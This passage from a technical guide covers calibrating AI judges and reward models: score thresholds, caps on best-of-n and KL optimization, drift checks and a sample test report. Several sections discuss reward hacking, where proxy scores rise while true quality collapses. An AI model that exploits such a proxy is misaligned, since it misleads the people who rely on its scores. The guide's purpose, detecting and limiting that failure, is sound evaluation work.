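Later work applies similar thresholds to other metrics. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026), 19 people made 970 comparisons of edited images. They agreed with two automatic metrics 43 to 64 percent of the time when the metric scores were closest, and 70 to 82 percent when the scores were furthest apart. *R^2LR* (2026), also on image editing, sets a separate threshold for each aspect of quality and counts differences below it as ties. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) treats scores as equal if they differ by less than 10 percent of the score range for that prompt. The 10 percent figure came from tuning against a benchmark rather than from asking people what differences they could see.

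To set a threshold for a new judge, a tester can ask people which output in each pair is better, without showing them the scores, and group the pairs by score difference. Suppose each group has 200 pairs, and people agree with the judge on 52 percent of pairs less than 0.2 points apart, 61 percent of those 0.2 to 0.5 apart, 78 percent of those 0.5 to 1 apart, and 88 percent of those more than 1 apart. If the tester requires at least 70 percent agreement, the minimum meaningful gain is 0.5 points, because the 0.5 to 1 group is the first whose lower one-sided 95 percent confidence limit, 73 percent, is above 70 percent.

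This threshold is for comparing two individual outputs. Comparing the average scores of two models needs a separate threshold, derived from pairs of models. In medicine, *On the use of meaningful score regions to interpret treatment effects* (2026) similarly discourages judging the difference between two groups by the change that matters to a single patient, because that threshold is too high.

### When to stop optimizing

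For best-of-n, the tester can cap n near the peak of the curve calculated from the labeled pool. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to tune the strength of selection to that peak. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers a warning sign that needs only proxy scores, but it is designed for cases where the scores already separate correct answers from wrong ones, and checking that still requires gold labels.

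A cap on n also caps the KL divergence, but a small KL divergence doesn't rule out rare failures. As Wahi notes, the chance of drawing one depends on how common it is and on the number of draws. A fault in 1 of 1,000 outputs appears in about 6 percent of sets of 64 draws, and if the proxy overrates the faulty output enough, the user gets it whenever it appears.

For training, the tester labels outputs at several optimization strengths. Suppose 58, 63, 65 and 60 percent are correct at KLs of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The cap should be 10, the last check before the fall. With 400 labels per check, the fall could be chance (z is about −1.5), but stopping at 10 loses little because the step from 5 to 10 gained only 2 points. The cap would also be 10 if the checks had ended there, because the proxy could still fail at higher KLs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that a proxy with errors among its highest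 scores can look fine at a small KL and then collapse as KL grows.

A KL cap also applies only to the training method used to set it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared an ordinary KL penalty with a method that keeps the model's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The KL penalty failed at KL distances where the other method still worked, so KL distance alone doesn't show whether the reward model is reliable.

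A tester can decide when to check by adapting a rule from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), which examines a new copy of the model each time the reward has risen by a fixed amount. The minimum meaningful gain is a natural choice for that amount. But quality can also fall while the reward is nearly flat, as happened late in training in the checklist experiments by Yang and colleagues, so the tester needs a maximum number of steps between checks too. *EvalStop* (2026) uses evaluation scores to stop training automatically. In simulations, 98 percent of its alarms were correct, but it has not been tested on real training runs.

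### What should trigger a new test

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New version of the judge or its prompt | Have it rescore a fixed set of labeled outputs |
| New model writing the outputs | Label a sample of its outputs and compare them with the old curve |
| New training method | Repeat the gold checks at several strengths |
| New mix of tasks | Draw a curve for each kind of task |
| Scores beyond the tested range | Label outputs there before relying on the scores |

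The fixed set in the first row detects only changes in the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeatedly rescores the same human-labeled answers with the current judge. Because the answers never change, a shift in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge. This method detected a switch to a new model version in all 60 runs.

Repeated checks need a suitable test, because an ordinary significance test, rerun after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75 percent of runs where nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. The bet starts with a stake of 1. If nothing has changed, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone checks.

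*PromptOps* (2026) points out that new user behavior or new kinds of cases can also make a judge less accurate, even if the judge itself hasn't changed. To detect this, Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend labeling 50 to 200 outputs from each new model. The tester subtracts the old curve's predicted quality from each output's gold label and checks whether the average difference is zero. In their experiment, three models passed and one failed, with quality 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure was easy to detect because that model had been instructed to be unhelpful. With 100 labels and a standard deviation of 0.25, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.07.

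Errors can cancel and average to zero. If the old curve is 0.1 too low for middling scores and 0.1 too high for top scores, a model with equal numbers of each will pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking ten score bins separately when this matters, which takes more labels.

Regular checks can catch changes that nobody announced. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that had people review about 300 outputs a week. The judge had to agree with the reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another. The judge passed every week of a large trial, but the reviewers still found recurring faults that the agreement figures did not show. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests recalibrating medical judges at set intervals, such as every quarter, and starting a formal review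 if people override more than 15 percent of verdicts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends also checking after any change of provider, numerical precision or sampling settings.

### What a test report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to tell whether the result covers a new use. Here is a report on an imaginary judge that picks answers to customers' billing questions.

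| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Picking the best of up to 16 answers from one model; not for training or for comparing models |
| Range tested | All ranks among 100 answers to each of 400 questions; scores from 2.1 to 9.6 |
| Gold labels | Two billing specialists, who didn't see the scores, marked each answer correct or incorrect; they agreed on 91 percent, and a third settled the rest |
| Bins, by rank within each question | Lowest 50%, next 30%, next 15%, next 4%, top 1% |
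| Labels per bin | 400, one from each question |
| Raw curve | 42, 55, 66, 73 and 64 percent correct |
| Test | Comparison of the top two bins, planned in advance, resampling whole questions: a fall of 9 points (95% interval 3 to 15) |
| Predicted quality | 51 percent correct at n = 1, 66 at n = 8, 68 at n = 16, 69 at n = 32 and 68 at n = 64 |
| Pressure up to which the result holds | n = 16 (KL 1.84); on 400 new questions, 67 percent of the selected answers were correct (interval 62 to 71) |
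| Test again if | The judge, its prompt, the model or the mix of questions changes, or scores exceed 9.6 |

The predicted quality comes from the bins, using the best-of-n weights. Although the dip is significant, it does little harm at n = 16, because only 15 percent of the selected answers come from the top 1 percent. Doubling n to 32 would add about one percentage point but require twice as many samples, so the team capped n at 16.

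The entry on use matters as much as the numbers, because someone who wanted to train a model on this judge's scores would learn from it that nobody had tested that use. Gui and colleagues warn that a diagnosis of a proxy's highest scores could help someone optimize against a weak reward model, so it's safer to keep the detailed curve out of the training process.
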